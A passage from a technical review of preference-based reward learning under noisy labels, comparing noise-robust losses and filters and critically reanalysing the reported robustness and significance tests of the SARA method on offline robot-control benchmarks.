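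If noisy labels are a problem because they carry too little information, more labels should help, and Cheng and colleagues found that they do. They trained simulated robots with a Bradley-Terry reward model and a noise filter, using labels that a program generated from the true reward with a fixed error rate. At an error rate of 30%, doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the average return on a walking task from 493 to 741. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the success rate from 38.8% to 80.0%. At an error rate of 20%, the same doublings raised the walking return from 806 to 894 and the button-pressing success rate from 92.2% to 93.4%. The extra labels helped more at the higher error rate, as one would expect if noise mainly increases the number of labels needed.

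Experiments with language models provide evidence at a much larger scale. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It scored 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300,000 comparisons. They then fitted much smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, using the ordinary pairwise loss without correcting for noise. To test each small model, they sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and scored that response with the large model.

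The best achievable improvement grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, the same trend persisted, but the curve fitted a little less well. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the next size up. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more samples before the errors average out. Similarly, in their theory, noise does not change the upper limit on the improvement, but it does affect how close a policy is guaranteed to get to that limit.

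This result shows that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward keeps improving with more data even when a third of the labels are wrong. It is weaker evidence about the flipped labels in the robot experiments, for three reasons. The measure of fit describes the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced quality at a given number of labels. Aouad and colleagues drew their noise from the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the errors fell on pairs of similar quality, where the model predicts them. Each reward model was trained on each comparison only once, which left little opportunity to memorise the labels.

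The largest run had 600 times as many comparisons as the hopper medium-replay dataset and 3,000 times as many as the datasets with 100 pairs. Even the smallest run had more comparisons than any of the six robot datasets. Results from large samples can therefore show that the Bradley-Terry formula has no basic fault without showing that it is a good choice for 100 labelled pairs.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

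The most direct repair puts the flips into the formula. Let $P$ be the reward model's probability for the label in the dataset. The usual loss is $-\log P$. If each label has a chance $f$ of being reversed, the probability of seeing that label is $(1-2f)P + f$, and the corrected loss is

$$-\log\left((1-2f)\,P + f\right)$$

The score gaps no longer have to account for the flips, so the $\ln 4$ limit disappears and the true gaps add up again. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip probabilities are right, the corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data.

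The correction also removes most of the problem that Rajaram and colleagues identify. With $f = 0.2$ and a score gap of 6, the pull of a flipped label falls from 0.998 to 0.007, because the model treats a label that contradicts a very confident prediction as a probable error. The ratio of a flipped label's pull to a correct label's pull is now at most $(1-f)/f$, which is 4 here, instead of growing without limit. The correction changes one line of the loss and keeps the pairs, the reward network and the rest of the Bradley-Terry formula.

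Two older corrections come from work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the corrections also apply to reward models. One is Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), which uses label smoothing to treat each label as correct with probability $1-f$, where $f$ is the assumed rate of flipped labels. If the model gives the labelled preference probability $P$, smoothing reduces the label's gradient on the reward gap from $1-P$ to $1-P-f$. The gradient reaches zero at $P = 1-f$, so with $f=0.2$ training stops widening a pair's gap at $\ln 4$, even if the network could memorise the label.

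The robust version, rDPO, by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, increases the pull to $1-P+f/(1-2f)$, which gives the right answer on average. For a pair with a score gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, a correct label pulls with 0.45 and a flipped label pulls the other way with 1.21. Weighted by how often each occurs, the total is $0.8\times0.45 - 0.2\times1.21$, about 0.12, which is the pull of a clean label without the correction. However, each label pulls harder, and at this flip rate the pull never drops below a third, even after the model agrees with the label. With few labels and a flexible network, rDPO would keep pushing a memorised error further, so it can be a poor choice for a dataset of 100 pairs even though it is unbiased on average.

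All of these corrections need a value for the flip rate $f$. An experimenter who flips the labels knows it, apart from errors already in the original labels, but someone collecting labels from people usually doesn't. Overestimating $f$ is risky. If the true rate is 20% and the corrected loss assumes 30%, the formula can't produce an agreement rate above 70%, so training would widen the score gap without limit on pairs where 74% of the labels agree.

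### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Some losses have the same best answer whatever the flip rate, as long as it is below one half. Write $\ell(\Delta)$ for the loss on a label that favours a clip with a lead of $\Delta$. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ is always the same constant $C$. With random flips the average loss becomes

$$(1-f)\,\ell(\Delta) + f\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2f)\,\ell(\Delta) + fC$$

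which is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The minimum stays where it was. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this property, because the sum of its two terms grows with the size of the gap.

Nishimori and colleagues build their method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), on symmetric losses. They report that it matched or beat existing robust methods at high noise levels, on a synthetic dataset and on language models. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the key step as treating reward modelling as binary classification. The data still consist of pairs, and only the penalty for disagreeing with a label changes.

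The simplest symmetric loss is the mean absolute error, $1-P$. Its gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude $P(1-P)$, which is the same for a correct and a flipped label (0.105 at a gap of 2). Flipped labels therefore no longer affect the model more than correct ones, but the model also learns slowly from correct labels that contradict a confident mistake. With a symmetric loss of this kind, the size of the gap also stops measuring how strong a preference is. If 60% of labellers prefer one clip, the mean absolute error is lowest when the model is completely certain of that clip.

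### Finding the wrong labels

Other methods try to find and remove wrong labels. Because a network learns the general pattern first, a flipped label tends to have a high loss early in training. Adaptive denoising training (ADT) therefore drops the comparisons with the highest loss at each step. The share it drops starts at zero and rises by 0.3 percentage points per step, up to 30%. Rajaram and colleagues added ADT to PT to make the baseline PT+ADT.

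That fixed maximum suits some flip rates better than others. With clean labels, ADT discards nearly a third of the correct comparisons, including difficult pairs from which the model could have learned the most. At a flip rate of 20%, dropping 30% of the comparisons could in principle remove every error, along with some correct labels. At 40%, even a perfect choice of which 30% to drop would leave 10 wrong labels among every 70 that remain.

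A theorem in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) supports, in principle, dropping unlikely labels when fitting a Bradley-Terry model. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an attacker who can alter a share $\epsilon$ of the comparisons in any way, which is much worse than random flips. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, a trimmed version of maximum likelihood recovers the weights with an error of order $\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$, nearly proportional to $\epsilon$. Nika and colleagues note that going beyond linear rewards would need robust estimation methods that, to their knowledge, don't yet exist. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a transformer trained on 100 labels.

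RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the fixed share with a threshold that adapts to the model. If the loss on correctly labelled pairs is at most 0.1, the model gives each correct label a probability of at least 0.905. Flipping such a label would reduce its probability to at most 0.095 and raise its loss to at least 2.35. RIME leaves out labels with a loss above roughly this value. It adds some tolerance to the threshold, largest early in training, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing and correct labels on new clips can also have a high loss. If the model gives a label a probability below one in a thousand, RIME instead reverses the label and trains on it.

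A filter like this works only if the model already fits the correct labels well, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the reward model a warm start. Before collecting any labels, they train it to predict an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. On the walking task with 30% wrong labels, RIME scored 741 with the warm start and 457 without it. With the warm start and label reversal but no filter, it scored 492.

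They also compared RIME with other methods of correcting for noise, at a label error rate of 30%. All of them build on PEBBLE, an earlier online method that fits a Bradley-Terry reward while the agent is training. The truncated cross-entropy in the table keeps the first four terms of the series expansion of the usual loss, which limits the loss on any one label to about 2.1. The first two columns are average returns and the last two are success rates.

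| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no repair | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| ADT | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Every repair except label smoothing beat the plain method on all four tasks, with large improvements on the button task. The averages come from five runs with wide spreads, so RIME's small lead over ADT on the quadruped is not meaningful. Label smoothing may have done badly partly because its setting corresponds to a 5% error rate, while the true rate was 30%. The table is strong evidence that a Bradley-Terry reward model that fails under noise can recover much of its performance without giving up pairwise comparisons.

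This is limited evidence about offline control, because at this error rate the four tasks used 1,000, 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 labels, which arrived in batches about the agent's latest behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also ran one test with real people, in which five students with no robotics background gave only 100 judgements to teach a hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. That is impressive for a Bradley-Terry reward, though it is one task, and an online agent can collect labels on whatever it is currently getting wrong. Rajaram and colleagues left RIME out of their comparison because it isn't straightforward to adapt to a fixed dataset.

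### Estimating how doubtful each label is

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, computes this probability with a small logistic model from features of the pair, such as the lengths of the two responses, and uses it in the corrected loss. Training alternates between the language model and the logistic model. A pair with an estimated flip probability of one half has no effect on training, and above one half the label counts as evidence for the response it marks as worse.

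UltraFeedback is a dataset of language-model responses. When 40% of its labels were reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. cDPO got 53.9% and rDPO 47.7%. FA-DPO got 70.8%, compared with 73.1% with no added flips. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels reversed, DPO got 65.0% and FA-DPO 78.9%.

These results overstate how well FA-DPO would correct random flips. The simulated flips depended on features of the responses, and the flip model had the same logistic form as the program that generated them. If flips were independent of content, the flip model could do no better than give every pair the same probability, which would reduce the method to the loss with a known flip rate. Because the simulated flips were not uniform, the poor scores of cDPO and rDPO are also weak evidence of how they would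 handle uniform flips.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the repair tested under conditions most like SARA's. Its experiments are offline and use PT and IQL on robot-arm tasks with 100 to 1,000 labels. A matching procedure transferred the labels from a different task and got 74.9% of them right on average. The modified PT predicts a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. It is trained to predict the labels both from the means and from rewards drawn at random around them, and an extra term in the loss stops the variance from shrinking to zero. The random draws probably make it harder to memorise a label, because a finely tuned gap between scores disappears when the scores vary randomly.

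With correct labels, PT succeeded in 83.8% of attempts on average. With the transferred labels its average fell to 71.2%, and the modified version reached 78.1%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The modified version beat PT in all ten combinations of source and target task, although some margins were only two or three points and each figure is based on five runs. The wrong labels in this comparison came from the transfer, but Liu and colleagues also tested random errors by reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of correct labels on three tasks. They report that the modified PT was clearly more robust at the higher rates.

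PT can therefore lose less performance to bad labels with a few hundred comparisons and an unchanged Bradley-Terry formula. The size of the benefit depends on the method used to handle the noise. ADT, the only one that Rajaram and colleagues tried, raised PT's average return by just 0.6 points over their whole experiment. Because they set the flip rates themselves, they could also have trained PT with a corrected loss, using almost exactly the right value of $f$. That comparison would show much more directly whether pairwise modelling is at fault.

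## How far each method falls when labels are flipped at random

Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with PT, PT+ADT and DPPO on the six robot datasets, at flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They ran every combination with eight random seeds, producing 192 policies per method. The seed controlled the training of both the reward model and the policy, so the spread in the results includes random variation from both stages.

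SARA, PT and PT+ADT differ only in how they turn labels into rewards. All three pass their rewards to the same IQL program, with settings recommended by Kim and colleagues and the original IQL paper. If those settings favour any method, it should be PT. DPPO has no reward and trains its policy in its own way, so its results mix the effect of the labels with that of a different policy learner. Rajaram and colleagues trained SARA's encoder for 2,000 epochs on hopper medium-expert, 10,000 on walker2d medium-replay and 4,000 elsewhere. If they chose those numbers by looking at returns, SARA had a small advantage.

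The results on three of the tasks show most of the overall pattern. Each entry is the average normalised return over eight seeds. The ± figure is a standard deviation that combines variation between seeds and between test episodes.

| Task | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | SARA | 84.7 ± 3.1 | 83.7 ± 3.5 | 82.9 ± 5.8 | 65.8 ± 28.9 |
| | PT | 74.5 ± 21.3 | 86.3 ± 7.9 | 49.8 ± 25.7 | 58.7 ± 17.9 |
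| | PT+ADT | 80.2 ± 16.1 | 77.1 ± 18.5 | 62.9 ± 24.0 | 53.9 ± 20.9 |
| | DPPO | 69.0 ± 18.4 | 70.8 ± 16.6 | 68.7 ± 19.8 | 32.5 ± 23.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | SARA | 80.5 ± 48.1 | 85.0 ± 32.4 | 85.2 ± 17.0 | 83.4 ± 26.2 |
| | PT | 89.6 ± 28.3 | 78.5 ± 30.1 | 68.1 ± 36.2 | 53.1 ± 24.9 |
| | PT+ADT | 71.3 ± 40.6 | 80.7 ± 27.3 | 79.0 ± 21.0 | 70.0 ± 29.2 |
| | DPPO | 108.1 ± 10.8 | 100.3 ± 20.4 | 28.9 ± 29.1 | 55.1 ± 8.2 |
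| Kitchen mixed | SARA | 50.5 ± 6.4 | 50.3 ± 7.9 | 49.0 ± 13.5 | 42.7 ± 16.3 |
| | PT | 53.3 ± 9.8 | 53.4 ± 9.7 | 44.7 ± 16.9 | 49.5 ± 19.8 |
| | PT+ADT | 53.5 ± 9.7 | 48.7 ± 13.8 | 41.6 ± 20.5 | 46.4 ± 20.5 |
| | DPPO | 43.6 ± 17.9 | 45.0 ± 20.1 | 46.1 ± 18.4 | 49.3 ± 14.8 |

SARA's score on hopper medium-replay barely changed until the flip rate reached 40%, and on hopper medium-expert it never fell below its starting value. On kitchen mixed, SARA started about 3 points behind PT, overtook it at 20% and ranked last at 40%.

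The effects were smaller on the other three tasks. On walker2d medium-expert, every method scored between 108 and 110 up to a flip rate of 20%. At 40%, PT dropped to 93.7 and PT+ADT to 89.8, while SARA and DPPO stayed near 109. On walker2d medium-replay, SARA fell from 78.2 to 68.3 as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, and PT fell from 74.4 to 61.5. On kitchen partial, SARA fell from 64.8 to 54.7 and PT from 59.5 to 50.9 over the same range, but PT+ADT beat both at 40% with 58.7.

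Some scores rise as more labels are flipped. PT did 12 points better on hopper medium-replay with 10% of its labels flipped than with none, and better with 40% flipped than with 20%. DPPO's return on hopper medium-expert nearly doubled between 20% and 40%. More wrong labels shouldn't help, so luck must account for a good part of these swings. Using eight seeds averages out luck in training, but it averages out luck in which labels were flipped only if each seed had its own draw of flips. If all eight shared one draw, an unlucky set of 20 flipped labels in a dataset of 100 pairs could badly lower a method's scores on every seed.

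### A higher level or a slower fall

A method can do well under noise because it was better to begin with or because it loses less as the noise grows. Only a smaller loss shows that it is robust. The averages below weight the six tasks equally, and both they and the two rows of losses are calculated from the published returns.

| Flip rate | SARA | PT | PT+ADT | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
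| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |
| Loss from 0% to 20% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 14.2 |
| Loss from 0% to 40% | 7.2 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 17.8 |

SARA and PT are one point apart with either 0% or 10% of labels flipped. SARA leads by 10.6 points at 20% and by 9.4 points at 40%. IQL trained on the environment's true reward averages 76.2 on the same tasks, so with good labels both methods perform about as well as they would with the true reward.

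SARA's curve is flat until 20% of labels are flipped and then bends downwards, roughly as the consensus argument predicts. But between 20% and 40%, SARA lost 7.0 points and PT lost only 5.8. SARA still fell less than PT overall, and nearly all of that difference arose between 10% and 20%.

As its fixed 30% discard would suggest, ADT does worse than plain PT when few labels are flipped and better when more are. It scored 1.4 points lower than PT at a flip rate of 0% and 3.5 lower at 10%, but 4.3 higher at 20% and 3.2 higher at 40%. At 20%, this modest filter lets a Bradley-Terry reward model close a bit over half of the gap between PT's fall and SARA's.

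An average over only six tasks can obscure differences between them. For each task, the next table gives SARA's change from its own 0% result minus PT's change from its own. A positive number means that SARA held up better.

| Task | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | −12.9 | +23.0 | −3.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | +15.6 | +26.2 | +39.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | −0.2 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
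| Walker2d medium-expert | +0.2 | +0.4 | +16.7 |
| Kitchen partial | −2.2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Kitchen mixed | −0.3 | +7.2 | −4.0 |
| Average | 0.0 | +9.6 | +8.4 |

With 10% of labels flipped, SARA's score changes more favourably than PT's on two of the six tasks. It does so on all six at 20%, though by less than one point on three of them, and on three at 40%. The two hopper tasks account for about four fifths of SARA's lead over PT at 20%, and for an even larger share of the difference between their falls. On the other four tasks, PT lost only about 2 points more than SARA. At 40%, SARA's average advantage comes entirely from the two medium-expert datasets, and the other four tasks slightly favour PT.

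These differences also depend on the 0% results, which are themselves noisy. PT's 74.5 on hopper medium-replay is ten points below what Kim and colleagues reported for the same labels. If PT had started at their 84.5, it would have fallen 35 points at 20% instead of 25, and at 40% it would have fallen further than SARA instead of less far. SARA's 0% result on hopper medium-expert is even less certain, with a standard deviation of 48.1, the largest in the experiment. SARA probably appears to improve under label noise there only because the 0% runs scored low by chance.

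### Which gaps exceed the noise

The published standard deviations give an upper bound on the standard error of each eight-seed average. If all of the variation came from differences between seeds, the standard error would be the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt 8$. Part of the variation comes from individual episodes, so the real standard error is smaller.

For hopper medium-replay at 20%, this ceiling is 9.1 points for PT, 2.1 for SARA and about 9.3 for the difference between them. SARA leads by 33.2 points, more than three times the ceiling for the difference, so chance variation in training is very unlikely to explain the gap alone. Across all 24 combinations of task and flip rate, the gap between SARA and PT is more than twice the ceiling in three: hopper medium-replay at 20%, hopper medium-expert at 40% and walker2d medium-expert at 40%. SARA leads in all three, and all are at the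 higher flip rates. The gaps in the other 21 could easily be due to chance, though some may be real because the ceiling is cautious.

The calculation assumes that training is the only source of randomness. If the seeds all used the same set of flipped labels, the calculation can't rule out that this set was particularly harmful to PT on hopper medium-replay.

Rajaram and colleagues describe SARA's performance as more stable. This is true of its averages across flip rates up to 20%, but less true of its individual runs. The standard deviation, averaged over the 24 combinations, is about 14 points for SARA and 16 for PT, and most of that difference comes from hopper medium-replay.

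### What the significance test tests

The revised paper supports its claim with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the differences between SARA's return and a baseline's across 24 combinations of task and flip rate. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, then adds up the ranks of SARA's wins and losses separately. If neither method were better, each sum would be about 150. Against PT, SARA won 16 and lost 8, and its losses were mostly small, so their ranks add up to only 57. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.0065. SARA won 18 and lost 6 against both PT+ADT ($p = 0.0016$) and DPPO ($p = 0.0011$).

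This test compares the methods' scores, not how fast those scores fall as more labels are flipped. A method that scored 4 points higher than PT at every flip rate would fall exactly as fast as PT, but it would win all 24 comparisons and pass easily. Something close to this happened on two tasks. At every flip rate, SARA led PT by 3.6 to 6.8 points on walker2d medium-replay and by 3.2 to 5.6 points on kitchen partial. Those two tasks account for eight of SARA's 16 wins. Six of the 24 comparisons involve no flipped labels.

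The p-values also assume that the 24 differences are independent, but they aren't. The four results for each task share a robot, a set of recordings and the same original labels, most of which stay unchanged even when 40% are flipped. If SARA's encoder happens to suit walker2d medium-replay, SARA will win there four times, and the test will treat those wins as four separate pieces of evidence.

One fix is to average over the four flip rates, leaving a single difference per task. SARA then leads PT by 12.0 points on hopper medium-replay, 11.1 on hopper medium-expert, 4.7 on walker2d medium-replay, 4.5 on kitchen partial and 2.9 on walker2d medium-expert, and trails by 2.1 on kitchen mixed. The same Wilcoxon test on these six differences gives $p = 0.0625$. The lowest p-value possible with six tasks is 0.031, which requires SARA to lead on all of them. It does so against PT+ADT, though by only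 0.6 points on kitchen mixed. Against DPPO it trails only on walker2d medium-expert, by 0.1 points, which again gives 0.0625. The evidence that SARA scores higher overall is therefore decent but weaker than the published p-values suggest.

Applying the Wilcoxon test to the differences in change from the earlier table, separately at each flip rate, also tests robustness. It gives $p = 0.56$ at 10%, $p = 0.031$ at 20% and $p = 0.69$ at 40%. The 20% result is weak evidence, since a standard correction for three tests would raise it to about 0.09. The evidence that SARA falls more slowly therefore comes less from consistency across tasks than from a few large collapses by PT that SARA avoided. Avoiding such collapses is what a robust method should do if wrong labels do harm by occasionally ruining a policy, but six tasks are too few to establish how often this happens.

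### From a 31% gain to a narrower claim

The paper's claims have changed between versions. The first version, from 2025, claimed a mean gain of 31% over the baselines at a flip rate of 20%. That number doesn't follow from the average returns at that flip rate, where SARA's is 16% higher than PT's, 9% higher than PT+ADT's and 40% higher than DPPO's.

Rajaram and colleagues presumably arrived at the 31% by taking SARA's percentage lead in each of the 18 pairings of a task with a baseline and averaging them, which gives 30.9% on the revised paper's returns. Averaging percentages gives a lot of weight to any baseline that collapses. On hopper medium-expert, SARA's 85.2 is 194% above DPPO's 28.9, and that single pairing supplies about a third of the total. SARA's average lead is 62% over DPPO, 19% over PT and 11% over PT+ADT, so two thirds of the 31% comes from DPPO. DPPO is the one baseline without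 a reward model, and it was already 8 points behind SARA with the original labels.

The revised paper makes weaker claims for SARA, calling its returns competitive and more stable. It adds the Wilcoxon test and correlations between learned and true rewards. It also says that SARA doesn't replace Bradley-Terry reward models when the labels are good, and recommends it when the labellers aren't experts. The returns fit these claims fairly well, since SARA beat PT on three of the six tasks with no labels flipped and on three with 10% flipped.

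Rajaram and colleagues write in the revision that individual baselines can drop by up to 73% on specific datasets as the share of flipped labels rises from 0% to 20%, while SARA's degradation is minimal. The 73% is DPPO's fall on hopper medium-expert, from 108.1 to 28.9. DPPO isn't a Bradley-Terry reward model, so this figure is weak evidence of how such models handle label noise. PT's largest fall over the same range was 33%, on hopper medium-replay, and PT+ADT's was 22%, on kitchen mixed. SARA's was 3%, also on kitchen mixed.

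DPPO's 73% drop on hopper medium-expert is an outlier even for DPPO. With 20% of labels flipped, it lost an average of 1.2 points on the other five tasks, so hopper medium-expert accounts for over nine tenths of its total decline. Its score there recovered to 55.1 with 40% of labels flipped, so the low score at 20% may be partly due to an unlucky draw of labels.

The revision's exact date and venue are unclear. In it, Rajaram and colleagues promise to release their training code "upon acceptance", which suggests that the revision was awaiting peer review. It doesn't appear in *Volume 7* (2026) of the Reinforcement Learning Journal, which holds the pre-proceedings of that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference.

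### The two datasets outside the main results

Rajaram and colleagues ran their experiment on two more datasets, pen-human and pen-cloned, in which a simulated hand from the Adroit collection has to turn a pen. They moved these results to the supplement because the returns were very noisy and the methods scored about the same, except DPPO, which did worse on pen-human. Within a single evaluation, one episode could score 179 and another below zero, presumably because the starting position was random.

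Yang and colleagues found a further reason why the methods can't be told apart on these datasets. They compared the human labels for both pen tasks with the true reward and found that 60% of the labels contradicted it for pen-human and 55% for pen-cloned. If Rajaram and colleagues used these labels, and if each contradiction counts as an error, then reversing another 20% at random would lower the error rates to 56% and 53%, so the experiment wouldn't measure robustness. It would be fairer to attribute the lack of a difference to the labels than to SARA, but the main table still shows only the six of eight tasks on which the methods could be told apart.

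Rajaram and colleagues left out AntMaze, a maze navigation benchmark, because Gaon An and colleagues had found a bug in the way it sets its goals. After they fixed the bug, even agents trained on the true reward scored below 12.

### Nobody else has reported a test of SARA

A search found no independent replications and no later paper that uses SARA as a baseline. The closest work is two papers from 2026. In one, Yang and colleagues added label noise on four tasks with a simulated quadruped and compared their method, FB-PbRL, with DPPO over five seeds. As the noise approached 50%, both methods got worse and FB-PbRL's lead shrank, as should happen with any method when its labels become close to random. The test did not include SARA, but it confirms that DPPO's returns fall under heavy label noise in a different environment.

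*PrefMoE* (2026) describes another reward model built to withstand noisy preferences. Its tests include the same four hopper and walker2d datasets, with labels from crowdworkers instead of experts. The baselines are a simple reward network without memory, a transformer called PrefMMT, and RIME-offline, a version of RIME for fixed sets of labels. RIME-offline would make it much easier to compare SARA directly with a strong noise filter on a Bradley-Terry reward.

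The central result could be checked with modest computing resources. IQL training took about 3.5 hours per policy on one GPU, and each reward model usually took under half an hour. Training SARA and PT on the two hopper datasets with 0% and 20% of labels flipped, using eight seeds each, would require 64 policies, or roughly 220 hours of policy training. If each seed used a fresh draw of flipped labels, the runs would also show whether PT's collapse on hopper medium-replay came from the flip rate or from one bad set of flips.

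## Which part of the method produces the difference

With a fifth of the labels flipped, PT lost about ten points on average, mainly because it collapsed on the two hopper tasks, while SARA lost almost nothing. SARA differs from PT in four ways. It discards the record of which clip beat which, trains with a contrastive loss, encodes clips in sets, and uses a cosine reward bounded between −1 and 1. Any of these could have prevented the collapses, but so could a more ordinary difference, such as a network less able to memorise its labels.

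### Dropping the pairs

Rajaram and colleagues take their theoretical support from Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only has to put options in the right order. They call this order consistency. For any two options with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the learned rewards must satisfy

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0$$

so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. A Bradley-Terry model aims for more than this, because it also tries to predict how often people prefer one option to the other.

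Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels also orders most pairs correctly. The theorem requires the model to disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels on new pairs. When 20% of the labels are random flips, even the true reward disagrees with 20% of them, so the theorem doesn't apply. A simpler calculation shows that a reward which orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly will agree with a share $(1-2f)a+f$ of labels flipped at rate $f$. At 20%, a reward that is right on 90% of pairs agrees with 74% of the labels, and one that is right on 80% agrees with 68%. The better reward always agrees more often, so with enough data, maximising agreement can still find it. That holds whether or not the model uses pairs, so it gives no reason to expect unpaired labels to be more robust.

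Order consistency is also a weaker guarantee for a robot than for a chatbot. A language model gives one response, so picking the best one only requires ranking the candidates correctly. A robot collects a reward at every step, and which behaviour has the highest total can depend on the sizes of those rewards. Suppose one behaviour earns 3 and then 0, for a total of 3, and another earns 2 and then 2, for a total of 4. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the individual steps, but the first behaviour now has the higher total, 9 against 8.

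Sun and colleagues instead propose splitting each pair into two separate examples, one marked "preferred" and the other "not preferred". They train an ordinary classifier on these examples and use its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as the reward, where $p$ estimates how often a response beats a randomly chosen opponent. Random flips preserve the order of these probabilities, so with plenty of data the ranking stays the same.

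The drawback of this simplicity is that the classifier ignores each clip's opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip with a true score of 0 beats a clip scoring −3 about 95% of the time, while a clip scoring 1 beats a clip scoring 2 only 27% of the time. In the classifier's training data, the clip scoring 0 will therefore usually be labeled "preferred" and the better clip, scoring 1, "not preferred". Random opponents even this out over thousands of comparisons, but perhaps not over 100.

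Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches using three language models, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels. They fitted three kinds of small reward model to fixed numerical representations of the responses: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier built from decision trees. Each fitted model then picked the best of many sampled responses (500 in the main comparison), and the same model that supplied the labels scored the choice. They repeated each setup with five random seeds.

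The noise test used 40,000 comparisons at each of six error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test at one fixed level of annotator skill, the classifiers did better than the Bradley-Terry model with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons.

This is the best available evidence that dropping the pairs helps, and the crossover near 10% resembles the robot results, where SARA and PT performed similarly until the flip rate passed 10%. But these experiments used language models and at least ten times as many comparisons as the largest robot dataset. The noise is different too, because the simulated annotators err as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The Bradley-Terry model therefore had the right formula for the errors and still did worse than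 the classifiers at high error rates, so a missing term for random flips can't explain the result. The gradient ratio that Rajaram and colleagues blame is unlikely to explain it either, because a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss has the same ratio.

Rajaram and colleagues present SARA as an implicit version of this classifier. They estimate the probability that a trajectory with embedding $z$ is preferred as

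$$P = \sigma\left(\cos(z,z_p^*)-\cos(z,z_n^*)\right)$$

where $z_n^*$ represents the non-preferred set. The link is loose. The difference between two cosines lies between −2 and 2, so this probability can't fall below 12% or rise above 88%, and training never fits it to the label of a single clip. The final reward then omits the second cosine. The theory for classifiers makes it reasonable to discard the pairs, but it doesn't explain SARA's results under noise.

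### What averaging does to random flips

Pooling the clips allows SARA to average over them, and for a fixed embedding the effect of flips on an average is easy to work out. Let $\mu_p$ be the average embedding of the clips that really won their comparisons and $\mu_n$ the average of those that really lost. Flipping a share $f$ of the labels at random swaps that share of clips between the sets, so on average the two means become

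$$\tilde\mu_p=(1-f)\,\mu_p+f\,\mu_n,\qquad \tilde\mu_n=(1-f)\,\mu_n+f\,\mu_p$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde\mu_p-\tilde\mu_n=(1-2f)(\mu_p-\mu_n)$$

Flipping preference labels shrinks the difference between the means of the preferred and rejected clips but does not change its direction. A reward that measures position along that direction will therefore rank clips the same way at any flip rate below one half.

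SARA's final reward uses only the preferred vector, and label flips can change that vector's direction. The direction stays the same if $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ point in opposite directions, as in the earlier single-feature example. If the two means are perpendicular and have equal length, flips tilt the vector towards the non-preferred mean by an angle whose tangent is $f/(1-f)$. The table shows this perpendicular case, with cosines for a clip exactly at the true preferred mean and one exactly at the true non-preferred mean.

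| Flip rate | Tilt | Cosine, preferred clip | Cosine, non-preferred clip | Gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1× |
| 10% | 6° | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 14° | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 34° | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 25× |

A tilt of 14 degrees is mild, and the preferred clip still scores far higher than the other clip. At 40% label noise, the gap between their scores is about a quarter of its size with clean labels, which is consistent with the drop in SARA's returns at that noise level.

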